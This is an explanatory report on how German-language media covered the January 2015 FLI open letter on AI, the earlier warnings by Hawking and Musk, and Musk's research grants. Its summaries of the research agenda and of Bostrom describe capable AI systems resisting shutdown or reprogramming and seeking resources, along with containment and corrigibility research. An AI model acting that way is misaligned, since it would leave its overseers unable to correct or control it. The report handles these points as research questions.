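# German press coverage of the January 2015 open letter on AI and the warnings of Hawking and Musk

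## The letter and the warnings that came before it

On 11 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US non-profit founded in 2014, published an open letter on artificial intelligence (AI). The signatories wanted more research on how to make AI "robust and beneficial". They included the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. On 15 January, as the campaign group Stop Killer Robots noted, Musk announced a donation of 10 million dollars for such research. German-language media reported on the letter and the donation.

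During 2014, Hawking and Musk both called AI a possible threat to humanity's survival, and the latest of those remarks came less than six weeks before the letter. The letter is far milder, so anyone checking a German article has to distinguish what the two men said in 2014 from what they signed in January 2015.

### The warnings of 2014

On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper The Independent published an article by Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The headline named only Hawking. Russell had co-written the standard textbook on AI, and Tegmark was a co-founder of FLI. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) began with *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film then in cinemas, and warned readers against dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. They wrote that success in creating AI "would be the biggest event in human history"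 but "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

The four argued that no law of physics prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, and that a machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design. They compared the situation to aliens announcing that they would arrive in a few decades, and asked whether humanity would simply tell them to call when they got here. Yet hardly anyone, they wrote, was doing serious research on the problem outside a few non-profit institutes (they named four, including FLI). Even this article, which spoke of the last event in history, ended by calling for more work on the risks.

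Musk's first widely quoted warning was a book recommendation. Pasick, in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced two tweets of 3 August 2014. In one, Musk called *Superintelligence*, by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, worth reading and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and thought this "increasingly probable". (A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system.)

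Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a machine intelligence that far exceeds human ability in almost every field. Humans dominate the planet because of a modest lead in general intelligence, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. The fate of people would depend on a superintelligence in the same way. Its builders could in principle give it human values, but Bostrom expects this to be difficult. They would probably get only one attempt, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences.

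German readers could probably buy Bostrom's *Superintelligenz* (2014) in translation before the January letter, since Suhrkamp's edition, translated by Jan-Erik Strasser, has a copyright date of 2014. Copies marked 2016 belong to a later special edition. The foreword is more cautious than Musk's tweets. In it, Bostrom does not argue that a breakthrough is close. He thinks superintelligence is likely this century but is not certain, and he warns that many of the book's arguments are probably wrong.

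Musk's best-known phrase dates from a symposium at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on Friday 24 October 2014. *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'* (Kedmey, 2014) quotes him as saying, "With artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon." Musk then mentioned the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure that he can control the demon, and added, "Didn't work out." He also spoke of the "biggest existential threat". An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. At MIT, Musk wanted an international regulatory framework to oversee the technology, which is more than the January letter asks for.

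In a BBC interview on 2 December 2014, reported in *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, Hawking said that "full artificial intelligence", once developed, "could spell the end of the human race". The interviewer had asked about his new speech system, which Intel had built with help from the keyboard company Swiftkey and which contained a simple form of AI. Hawking found such simple forms very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass humans and then redesign itself ever faster. People, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded", he said.

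The BBC also quoted someone less worried than Hawking. Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot, believed that humans would stay in charge "for a decently long time" and was betting that AI would be a positive force. Hawking had written "might" in May and said "could" in December, so a headline with "will" overstates his claim.

### The conference in Puerto Rico

A month after the BBC interview, FLI brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and ethicists in San Juan, Puerto Rico. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the meeting ran from 2 to 5 January 2015 and aimed to find research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. FLI, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge supported the meeting. The scientific organising committee included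 the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, senior researchers from Google and Microsoft, and Russell and Tegmark.

The programme had sessions on the economy, on law and ethics, and on how and when human-level AI might arrive. Another session, under the heading "science or fiction?", dealt with the "intelligence explosion", the idea that a machine could improve itself at a rapidly increasing pace. Musk and Bostrom spoke in that session. Hawking's name is not in the programme or the caption of the group photograph.

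The organisers admitted no media, and nobody could pass on a participant's statements without that person's permission. Newspapers therefore had few sources besides the letter, its attachment and what participants chose to tell them.

### The text of the January letter

The Future of Life Institute's January 2015 letter, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence: An Open Letter", runs to four paragraphs. Much of it is a sober account of the field. It uses "intelligence" to mean roughly the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences. The signatories list recent successes in speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles and machine translation. They add that even small improvements are now worth large sums of money, which attracts more investment.

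The open letter argues that everything civilisation has to offer comes from human intelligence, so nobody can predict what people might achieve once AI magnifies it. It calls an end to disease and poverty "not unfathomable". This passage repeats the 2014 Independent article almost word for word, though the article also mentioned an end to war as a hope. The letter omits the article's line about the last event in human history.

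The signatories think it is important to research how to reap the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", but they don't name any pitfalls or use the word elsewhere in the letter.

The open letter calls for "expanded research" on keeping AI robust and beneficial as it grows more capable, meaning that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". The research should span economics, law, philosophy, computer security and the branches of AI itself. The letter describes this work as important and timely, and says there are concrete directions that people can pursue today. It makes no demands on governments or companies.

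The letter was mildly worded because Tegmark wanted common ground between two groups, both of which signed it. One saw superintelligent AI as an existential risk. The other, which included Oren Etzioni, the head of the Allen Institute for AI, felt that one-sided media attention to the risks was giving the field a bad name.

### The research priorities document

Only the attachment, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, describes the pitfalls. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted the first version with advice from many of the conference's participants. Daniel Dewey worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. The version of 23 January is dated twelve days after the letter, so the text that reporters saw on the first day may have differed in places.

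Most of the short-term part covers topics familiar to readers of the business pages. On the economy, it calls for forecasts of which jobs machines will take over and when, and for studies of policies such as retraining or a basic income. On law, it discusses who is liable when a driverless car causes an accident. If such cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, it notes, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It also raises questions about privacy and autonomous weapons.

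The technical work falls under four headings:

- Verification: proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?").
- Validity: making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways ("Did I build the right system?").
- Security: preventing deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control: keeping meaningful human control once the system is running ("OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?").

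Verification proves that if an AI system's environment satisfies assumptions φ, its behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Validity is a separate matter, because a system with a flawless proof can still be harmful if φ is false in the real world or ψ fails to capture what people wanted. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can also empty its container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This behaviour satisfies ψ, but the requirement should have been to keep the floor clean.

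The long-term part concerns systems that learn as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. The authors do not predict that anyone will build one, but they argue that the probability is not negligible and so justifies a modest investment, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They add that confident denials have a poor record, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933.

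The same headings cover harder problems here. Nobody knows how to write down human values completely enough for a machine to act on them, and even putting a whole body of law into such a form is far out of reach. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" therefore suggests research on systems that infer what people want by watching them. It also proposes work on "containers", closed environments for systems that might do harm outside them.

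Their argument about control comes closest to Bostrom's. A system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid interruptions, including being switched off or reprogrammed. This can happen even if nobody builds in a will to survive. They call systems that do not resist such changes "corrigible" and consider research on them feasible and useful. More information and more freedom of action help with many tasks, so they expect a capable system to seek these as well, whatever its goal.

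The most alarming sentence in the document is quoted from the plan for a long-running Stanford study of AI. It raises the possibility that "we could one day lose control of AI systems" to superintelligences that threaten humanity. The next question in the Stanford text is whether such an outcome is possible at all. Just before this quotation, Russell and his co-authors quote a 2008–09 panel of AI researchers that reported "overall skepticism about the prospect of an intelligence explosion" but still wanted more research.

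### What the signatories did not write

The January letter does not contain the words "risk", "danger", "threat" or "superintelligence", any prediction of catastrophe, or any date for human-level AI. In the week of its publication, a post on the website of CRASSH, a humanities research centre in Cambridge, supported the letter and described human-level AI as decades away, "or possibly even centuries".

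The signatories did not ask for a halt or a ban either, as Gizmodo's *Prominent Scientists Sign Letter of Warning About AI Risks* pointed out. Even on autonomous weapons, the research priorities document only poses questions, such as whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban and then enforce the ban. The demand for a ban came in a separate letter of 28 July 2015, which Hawking and Musk also signed. The Future of Life Institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) describes that letter as advocating a global ban on developing offensive autonomous weapons.

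Some people nevertheless saw the research agenda as an attack on the field. In a later version of the agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) "vigorously contest" the label "anti-AI".

The letter was easy to confuse with the research priorities document attached to it. AFP (2015) did so in a wire story, an agency report of the kind that many outlets print with few changes. *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* listed weapons, liability for driverless cars and the loss of control over AI as concerns "raised in the letter", but all three come from the attached document.

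### Signatories and dates

AI researchers fill the top of the list of signatories. When *AI Magazine* reprinted the letter at the end of 2015, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), it listed the earliest signatories in the order they had signed. Russell comes first. More than thirty people come before Musk and more than forty before Hawking, including the leading neural network researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. A signatory from Germany, Klaus-Dieter Althoff of the University of Hildesheim, editor-in-chief of the *German Journal on Artificial Intelligence*, appears further down. Though lower on the list than many researchers, Hawking and Musk both sat on FLI's scientific advisory board, and CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) names both as CSER advisers.

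Reports give very different totals because people could go on signing after publication.

| Date of the count | Signatories | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 January 2015 | over 70 | CSER |
| 12 January 2015 | "hundreds" | AFP |
| Winter 2015 | nearly 7,000 | *AI Magazine* reprint |
| February 2016 | over 8,000 | Russell and colleagues |
| Today's page | 11,251 | Future of Life Institute |

The figure of over 150 signatories also appears and dates from the first days. The figure of over 1,000 is probably from somewhat later, since the University of Washington's *UW's Calo, Weld advocate research for 'robust, beneficial' artificial intelligence* (2015) still reported hundreds on 14 January. But thousands of people also signed the July letter, so an article that gives a number of that size could be about either letter.

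Sources also give different dates for the letter. FLI's page now shows 28 October 2015 as the day of publication, which cannot be right, because FLI's own announcement, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015), is dated 11 January, as is CSER's notice. Accounts that give 12 January probably follow the first press reports. FLI's page about the January conference also has an October date. FLI probably moved its older pages to a rebuilt website in October, and they took on the date of the move. *November Newsletter* (Conn, 2015) announced a redesigned FLI news site on 18 November 2015, and the letter's present web address differs from the one that AFP printed in January.

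## German news reports on the warnings and the letter

Searches of Spiegel, FAZ, Zeit, heise and Der Standard found no German-language news report on the warnings of 2014 or on the January letter. The searches did not cover the Süddeutsche Zeitung, Welt, Golem, Deutschlandfunk, ORF, NZZ or Tages-Anzeiger by name, so the results do not show that German newsrooms ignored the story. On 16 January the Süddeutsche Zeitung (2015) did run a page of essays on thinking machines, with a note about pessimists who fear that machines will seize power.

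This report therefore has no German news reports to compare with the letter. It is easier to establish what material an editor in Hamburg or Vienna could have used, and how English-language outlets used it.

### What the news agencies supplied

AFP published a story from London on 3 December 2014, the day after the BBC broadcast its interview with Hawking. SpaceDaily's copy, *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014), opens with the possible end of humanity and adds AFP's own comparison of Hawking's scenario to the "Terminator" films. The agency kept Hawking's "could" and quoted his remark that simple forms of AI had proved very useful. A newspaper that printed these paragraphs unchanged would have reported Hawking accurately, though with the film reference added.

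Three days later, *Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014), a feature on the debate that Hawking had set off, opened with the psychotic computer HAL 9000 from *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the humanoids of *I, Robot* and the Terminator. It then turned to Hawking, whom Ingham and Mollard credited with bringing a "dark, dystopian view" of AI back into the headlines.

AFP's story of 12 January on the letter, *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus*, is much drier and doesn't mention films, superintelligence or the "end of the human race". The only signatories it names are Hawking, Tallinn and Musk, and it then lists universities and companies. It quotes three passages from the letter, on the steady progress of AI research, its huge potential benefits and avoiding pitfalls. The possible loss of control over AI comes last in the story's list of concerns. AFP also printed the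 letter's web address, so any editor could have noticed that this list came from the attachment.

In its first sentence, AFP wrote that the signatories wanted a renewed focus on safety and ethics "to prevent dangers to society", which is a little stronger than the letter's "pitfalls". But readers of the whole story would have learned that the signatories expected great benefits and wanted more research.

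Some outlets printed the AFP report nearly unchanged. The US trade magazine Industry Week ran *Scientists urge artificial intelligence safety focus* on the same day, with the same headline and almost the same opening. The most visible change is a tag after the names of Microsoft and IBM, which apparently refers to the magazine's own list of companies. German newspapers may have worked from a different text, since AFP also has a German-language service and most of them subscribe to dpa, the German news agency.

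AFP's January story is still useful for checking any German report that turns up. If a report includes Hawking's sentence about the end of the human race, someone added it from the December material, because the AFP story does not contain it. The report should credit the sentence to the BBC interview.

### The complaint in Popular Science

Within days of the letter's publication, the US magazine Popular Science accused other journalists of lying about it. Its article *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) criticized the headlines of the technology site CNET and of BBC News. It complained that news outlets were treating the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines and to rein in research, when the text was "a pretty bloodless affair".

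The magazine blamed the way journalists produce such articles. They read the letter online but interview none of the people behind it. Instead of providing context, they repeat old quotations from Musk and Hawking, neither of whom is an AI researcher, and add a frightening headline.

Popular Science had talked to two people involved, including Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell University who contributed to the letter and the research priorities document. Selman said that the popular press "goes for this really extreme angle of superintelligence". He and his colleagues wanted to show that this was one possible worry and "not that big of a worry for us". He was more concerned about systems that receive a broad goal and reach it in a way nobody anticipated. He also doubted that a machine could improve itself explosively, arguing that more computing power does not help much if the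 number of variables in the problem grows just as fast. But he would not rule this out, and thought that "a few people" should study whether the idea makes sense at all.

Viktoriya Krakovna, one of FLI's founders, was alarmed that reporters had written almost exclusively about superintelligence. She said the organisers had wanted to present AI researchers as responsible people trying to build beneficial machines.

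The BBC's headline, "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", supports the complaint. The blogger Tomi Engdahl copied it into a comment on the page *Stephen Hawking talking technology*. The signatories made no such pledge and asked for more research. But the article's first sentence describes a letter "pledging to ensure artificial intelligence research benefits mankind", which is close to what they signed. Gizmodo had a similar mismatch, with "Letter of Warning" in the headline and responsible oversight and the "societal benefit" of AI in the text. In both cases the headline is the least reliable part, which is a good reason not to judge a German article by its headline alone.

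Interviews were not essential for getting the story right. *Hawking and friends*, a short piece on the British technology site The Register, quotes only the published documents and the earlier warnings. It has a joke about enslavement under the headline and begins with a call for "greater caution", but it also describes the attached research paper, including its passages on unemployment and inequality, and quotes the letter on disease and poverty. The writer had evidently opened the paper, which seems to have mattered more than interviewing anyone. The piece calls the letter's tone "considerably more upbeat" than what Hawking and Musk had been saying. It credits Hawking's sentence to the BBC interview of the month before, though it misquotes him as saying "true" artificial intelligence instead of "full".

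Popular Science also overstated its case. "Lying" is too strong a word for a report with a bad headline but a fair first sentence. The research priorities document discusses losing control of very capable systems, a section the magazine acknowledged but attributed to an "extreme minority" of researchers. The two most famous signatories had both spoken of catastrophe in the preceding three months, and reporters can fairly mention this as long as they distinguish the interview from the letter.

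When Musk announced his donation on 15 January, he spoke of scenarios in which human civilisation does not recover. Popular Science then added an update to its article, conceding that it had either underplayed FLI's interest in immediate work on superintelligence or underestimated "just how panicked Elon Musk is".

FLI's own record of the coverage does not show how the German press reported the letter. The 13 outlets that Galef listed with the announcement of the letter all publish in English. They include Popular Science, the BBC and CNET, but the list does not mention their disagreement. At the end of the month, Galef (2015) added WIRED and the Financial Times in *January 2015 Newsletter* and wrote of "media outlets around the world", but again named no German-language title. FLI called the first list a sample, and as an American organisation it probably collected what its staff could read.

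### English articles on a German site

The closest thing to a German report from that week is an English article on CIO.de, the German website of a magazine for IT managers. The site published CIO's *Elon Musk aims to prevent rise of the machines* the day after Musk's pledge. The headline gives the sum in pounds, so the author probably wrote for British readers and the German site republished the article. The article describes the letter as "warning against the dangers of uncontrolled development of AI". It also calls Musk the former head of SpaceX, though he still held that post.

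The phrase about uncontrolled development has some basis in the attachment, where control is one of the research headings, but it is wrong as a description of the letter. Two more English articles on CIO.de repeated it after Hawking spoke at the Zeitgeist 2015 conference in London. CIO's *Zeitgesit 2015* (2015) (the misspelling is the site's) and CIO's *Future of Humanity* (2015) recalled the letter in nearly identical words as a warning that AI development "should not go on uncontrolled". A few lines later, the second article quoted the signatories' actual statement that research on robust and beneficial AI is important.

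CIO also carried the opposite view in *Scientists say AI fears unfounded, could hinder tech advances* (2015), a 29 January report from a conference of AI researchers in Austin, Texas. Etzioni, who had signed the letter, said there that AI "will empower us not exterminate us" and worried that the field would suffer if people took some of the warnings literally.

### German texts from later in 2015

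The warnings reached German-language publications during 2015. In an interview, the trade paper Computerwoche (2015) asked the AI researcher Wolfgang Wahlster about them without naming Hawking, Musk or the letter. Wahlster dismissed the threat to humanity as science fiction.

*Künstliche Intelligenz* (Mannino, Althaus et al., 2015), a discussion paper from the Stiftung für Effektiven Altruismus, an effective altruism foundation, took the warnings more seriously. Mannino and his colleagues wrote in November that well-known scientists and entrepreneurs had stressed the urgency of the subject that year. They listed Russell, Bostrom, Hawking, Tegmark, Musk and others as representatives of a movement for AI safety. The paper is advocacy, not journalism, but it shows that a German text for general readers could cover both the practical uses of AI and its long-term risks. It discusses driverless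 cars, medical diagnosis and jobs before superintelligence, which it considers a possible existential risk. Its first recommendation is a factual and rational debate ("sachlich-rationaler Diskurs") that would reduce prejudice and direct attention to the most urgent safety questions. Mannino and his colleagues reject a ban on all risky AI research because they expect the work would move to countries with lower safety standards.

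### Reports on the July letter

German reports on the July letter are easier to find and can be mistaken for reports on the January one. On 28 July, the Austrian start-up site brutkasten published *Hawking, Musk und 1000 Wissenschaftler warnen vor AI-"Kalaschnikows von morgen"* (2015) ("Hawking, Musk and 1,000 scientists warn of AI 'Kalashnikovs of tomorrow'"). The article opens with the idea that AI in the wrong hands could enslave humanity and even wipe it out, which it attributes to Hawking's Zeitgeist appearance. It turns to weapons only after that, as a "new scenario". The verb "warnen" ("warn") is fair for this letter, since its signatories wanted a ban.

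Some weeks later the weekly Jungle World ran an article with interviews on the same subject. In *Rechnende Colts* ("Calculating Colts"), Brimmers called the letter a petition, got the organisation's name slightly wrong, as "Future For Life Institute", and named Hawking, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak as signatories. All three also signed the January letter, as did Russell and colleagues, so these names don't show which letter a German article is about. The terms "Verbot" (ban) and "autonome Waffen" (autonomous weapons) and the article's date are much better clues.

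## Musk's 10 million dollars and how it was reported in German

Musk announced his donation on Thursday 15 January 2015 and gave the signatories of the January letter as his reason. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* on the robotics site Robohub, quoted his statement: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." Musk said he agreed with them and was therefore committing 10 million dollars to research aimed at keeping AI beneficial for humanity. His wording was much calmer than in his remarks at MIT three months earlier, when he spoke of demons.

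FLI ran the programme, but the grants came from a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. In such a fund, a charity holds the money and pays it out on someone else's advice. FLI collected the applications, had experts review them and recommended who should receive grants.

On the day of the announcement, CSER (2015) wrote that researchers anywhere in the world could apply. Most of the money would go to technical AI research, and the rest to AI-related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. CSER was hardly neutral, since Musk was one of its advisers and it shared in the programme's largest grant six months later.

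### What the money could pay for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its request for proposals (RFP) later that month. Its *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) now has a December date, but it describes the programme as "announced this month" and gives 1 March as the first deadline. The first round was worth about 6 million dollars, for projects of up to three years at universities and other non-profit institutions. Small teams could ask for roughly 100,000 to 500,000 dollars, and applicants proposing a new research centre on AI policy could ask for 500,000 to 1.5 million.

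FLI expected to spend very roughly half of the money on computer science and 20% on policy. Law, ethics and economics together would get 15%, and education and outreach another 15%. CSER had announced that the majority would go to computer science, which is a little more than FLI's estimate, but FLI had not fixed the shares and wanted to adjust them to the applications it received.

Projects had to make AI more robust or more beneficial. Work that only made AI more capable did not qualify, which excluded most ordinary AI research. Eligible legal and ethical questions included how a driverless car should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of expensive damage, and whether national standards should settle this. For education, FLI was willing to fund short non-technical courses on AI for journalists.

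FLI gave priority to research that would still help if AI came to far exceed its abilities at the time. Work on present-day problems could also get priority if it was likely to be a first step towards solving the later ones. FLI wanted projects that other funders would pass over as too speculative or too long-term, and it told applicants that projects suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for funding from the US National Science Foundation or a corporate laboratory.

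The call is more dramatic than the January letter. In it, FLI restored the line about the last event in human history, which the letter had left out, and mentioned the concern that machines could replace humans "on the job market and perhaps altogether". From late January, a reporter who wanted to connect Musk's money with human extinction could therefore quote FLI, which was distributing the money, instead of relying on the old interviews.

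### Reports on the pledge

Ten searches with German search terms found no German-language report on the donation. The search terms included the names of only three outlets: heise, Golem and the Austrian technology site futurezone. Spiegel, FAZ, Zeit, Welt, Handelsblatt, Der Standard and NZZ may well have covered it.

The English article on CIO.de is the only report on the pledge found on a German site. CIO presents the money mainly as research funding. The headline describes Musk as preventing the "rise of the machines", the subtitle of the third *Terminator* film, but also mentions that he is backing AI research. The text quotes Musk's reason and connects the donation with the letter he had signed earlier that week.

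The CIO article covers the terms reasonably well for its length. It reports that the programme is global, that it includes economics, law, ethics and policy, and that applications open the following Monday, but it omits that technical research was to get the larger share. It also states that industrial and individual researchers could apply. Under the call, the grants were for people at non-profit institutions, and FLI offered to put anyone employed elsewhere in touch with an organisation that could administer the grant. The journalist wrote before the application portal opened and may not have known this.

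Two sources from 2015 confirm that CIO was wrong about Musk's job at SpaceX. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (July 2015) named him as CEO of both Tesla and SpaceX, as did Vanian's *Why Elon Musk is donating millions to make artificial intelligence safer* (2015) in the US business magazine Fortune.

Most of the alarm in CIO's article comes from Hawking, whose remarks about the end of the human race take up two paragraphs. CIO correctly credits them to the BBC and dates them to the month before, but a hurried reader could easily have taken them for part of the case for the donation.

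For comparison, CNNMoney's *Elon Musk gives $10M to fight killer robots* (2015) does present the money as a defence against hostile machines. It opens with robots and computers "intent on destroying mankind", reports that Musk sees this as a real threat, and then recalls his remarks at MIT. CNNMoney had some grounds for this, because Musk talked about the end of civilisation when he announced the gift. But campaigners already used "killer robots" to mean autonomous weapons, and whether to ban some of these was one of many questions in FLI's call.

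Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, listed eight outlets that had covered the pledge, again all English-language ones.

### The grants of July 2015

On 1 July FLI announced which projects it had chosen. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) reports that 37 of nearly 300 applicants were to receive about 7 million dollars. Three projects were about AI systems that learn what people prefer by watching them, an idea from the research priorities document. Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University wanted AI systems to explain their decisions to humans, and Michael Webb of Stanford planned to study how to keep AI's economic effects beneficial.

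Other projects were closer to the headlines. Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was to work on keeping superintelligent systems in line with human values. Heather Roff received 136,000 dollars, about 2% of the round, to study how AI-driven weapons could remain under "meaningful human control", according to an English press report on the Oxford Martin School's page *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. A January report that Musk was paying to fight killer robots would therefore have been accurate for only a very small part of the money.

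Many of the projects sound quite ordinary. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* page describes one on software that writes programs from a user's examples. Such software can give a correct but useless result, such as returning just "a" when someone asks for a word that starts with the letter "a". The researchers wanted it to infer what the user probably meant, as a human listener would. Musk's money also funded a one-day meeting in Washington on AI and the future of work. The applicants wanted an informed discussion in place of "typically-alarmist and over-the-top accounts disseminated by the mainstream media".

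The largest grant went to a joint centre of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge. The University of Oxford put it at 1 million pounds. The press report put it at 1.5 million dollars, which was about the same at the exchange rate of the time and the most the call allowed for a centre. Bostrom, who directed the Oxford institute, said that Musk had "decided to actually do something about it". FLI had experts review all the applications, but a newspaper could fairly have mentioned Musk's connections with both Bostrom and CSER.

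Open Philanthropy, a US funder that grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and the foundation Good Ventures, contributed 1,186,000 of the 7 million dollars because it thought there were more good proposals than money. Musk's contribution to this round was capped at 6 million dollars, which FLI had to spend at 2 million a year for three years. This made short projects awkward to fund, because a one-year project would have left its share of the second and third years' budgets unspent. Open Philanthropy's grant solved this problem, and many applicants also agreed to spread their projects over a longer period.

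Open Philanthropy also had reservations. It considered the biggest risk to be that the research might turn out to be useless. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between the two rounds, possibly because long proposals for fairly small sums were not worth the trouble. Their withdrawal may be one reason deep learning was under-represented. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), an August version of the same text, also discloses personal ties. Daniel Dewey, who helped run the competition for FLI, was a friend and former colleague of a GiveWell analyst involved in the decision, and MIRI's director shared a house with two others. All of this was public by the end of the summer and would have been more useful to a critical journalist than killer robots.

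The different sums are easy to mix up:

| Sum in US dollars | What it refers to | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 million | Musk's pledge of January 2015 | Siegel |
| about 6 million | Planned size of the first round | Future of Life Institute |
| 1,186,000 | Open Philanthropy's addition | Open Philanthropy |
| about 7 million | Awards announced on 1 July 2015 | Kumar |
| 6.5 million | First-round awards on FLI's later programme page | Future of Life Institute |
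| 4 million | Part of Musk's pledge left for later | Kumar |

FLI planned to spend the remaining 4 million on whichever areas looked most promising. In *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, Conn (2018) reported ten more grants, again with money from Musk. If those 2 million dollars came from the original pledge, the two rounds together used a little under 8 million of it.

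### Tegmark and the Terminator

FLI announced the grants in the week *Terminator Genisys* opened in cinemas and took the opportunity to distance itself from the film. Kumar quotes Tegmark, FLI's president, as saying that the Terminator scenario is dangerous because it "distracts from the real issues", not because it will come true. Tegmark added that the 37 teams should help to solve these issues.

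Tegmark's "real issues" included superintelligence as well as jobs and traffic law. Fallenstein's project was explicitly about superintelligence, and FLI had given priority to research that would hold up for very advanced systems. Tegmark rejected the film's picture of the danger. An article that used his remark to show that FLI had no interest in superintelligence would be as wrong as one that illustrated the remark with a picture of a robot skeleton.

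The English press report on the Oxford Martin School's site quotes the remark in full, under a headline about Musk saving the world from "evil AI". It also wrongly describes FLI as using the whole 10 million dollars for the 37 projects. Vanian did better, telling his readers that the disasters Musk had in mind were more practical than those in Hollywood films. His example was a robot that runs a red light, which raises the question of who should get the ticket. He also passed on Dewey's comparison of AI research to a nuclear power plant, where one engineer makes the reactor more efficient and another makes sure that it doesn't blow up. But Vanian, too, counted all 7 million dollars as part of Musk's donation, although he named Open Philanthropy as a partner.

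Searches in German found no report on the July grants either, although one of them was a local story for Swiss newspapers. It went to IDSIA, an AI laboratory in the Italian-speaking canton of Ticino, for research on machines that improve themselves. The laboratory's researchers doubted that anyone could prove in advance that such a machine would remain benevolent, because the proofs depend on an idealised picture of the world. They preferred a machine that makes many small, reversible changes to itself, tests each one against experience and keeps those that work. The project studied how to guide and test such a machine while it is still growing.

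FLI may have made little effort to reach foreign newspapers. Open Philanthropy described it as an all-volunteer organisation and noted that no public relations professional had taken part in the grant process, but was still pleased with how the publicity had gone.

In December 2015 the South Tyrolean news site Stol.it reported in German that Musk and the investor Sam Altman would lead OpenAI, a new non-profit institute with a billion dollars for AI research. According to the report, the institute aimed to promote digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity and expected to spend only a small part of the money in the first few years. The wording of this aim could be confused with FLI's "beneficial", but a German article that mentions "eine Milliarde Dollar" is about OpenAI, not the January pledge.

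Musk later left OpenAI and founded a competitor, xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, according to the International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (November 2026).

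## Essays and interviews in the German papers

The fullest German text from the week of the letter is a page of essays in the Süddeutsche Zeitung. On Friday 16 January 2015, the day after Musk announced his donation, the paper devoted page 13, in its Feuilleton (arts and ideas section), to the question "Was denken Sie über Maschinen, die denken?" ("What do you think about machines that think?"). The question came from John Brockman, a literary agent who puts one question a year to scientists and artists on his website edge.org.

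The Süddeutsche printed nine answers in German and told readers that more than 100 would appear at full length on the website the next day. According to Edge's *Was denken Sie über Maschinen, die denken?* (2015), it also published the nine online, three a day from 16 to 18 January, so a link to one part leads to only three of them.

The page does not mention the letter, Hawking or Musk. Most of the contributors had probably written their answers before the letter appeared. Tegmark, whose text is not among the nine, wrote his afterwards. In his answer on Edge, he complained that within a day the media had described the letter as "apocalyptic" and as "warning of a robot uprising".

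A photo caption divides the debate into pessimists, who fear that machines will seize power, and optimists, who hope for the singularity, "the awakening of the synthetic mind". It dates the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov to 1996, but Deep Blue won one game and lost the match that year, then won the rematch in 1997. Its definition of the singularity is also unusual. Psychologie Heute (2016), a German psychology magazine, used the more common one, the point at which machines start to improve themselves and no longer need people. A machine could do that without any inner life. The caption treats whether machines could feel and whether people could control them as one question, and few of the nine contributors fit either camp.

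### Metzinger on machines that suffer

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, was the only contributor based in Germany. Unlike Hawking and Musk, who had warned of harm to people, he was concerned about harm to the machines.

Metzinger begins with human beings, who have fragile bodies, live in a dangerous world and know that they will die. Their brains work constantly to keep nasty surprises unlikely. In his view, people are clever because they can feel hurt and regret. A machine with no vulnerable body and no knowledge of death might lack whatever drives people to think, and he asks why it should care about its own thoughts.

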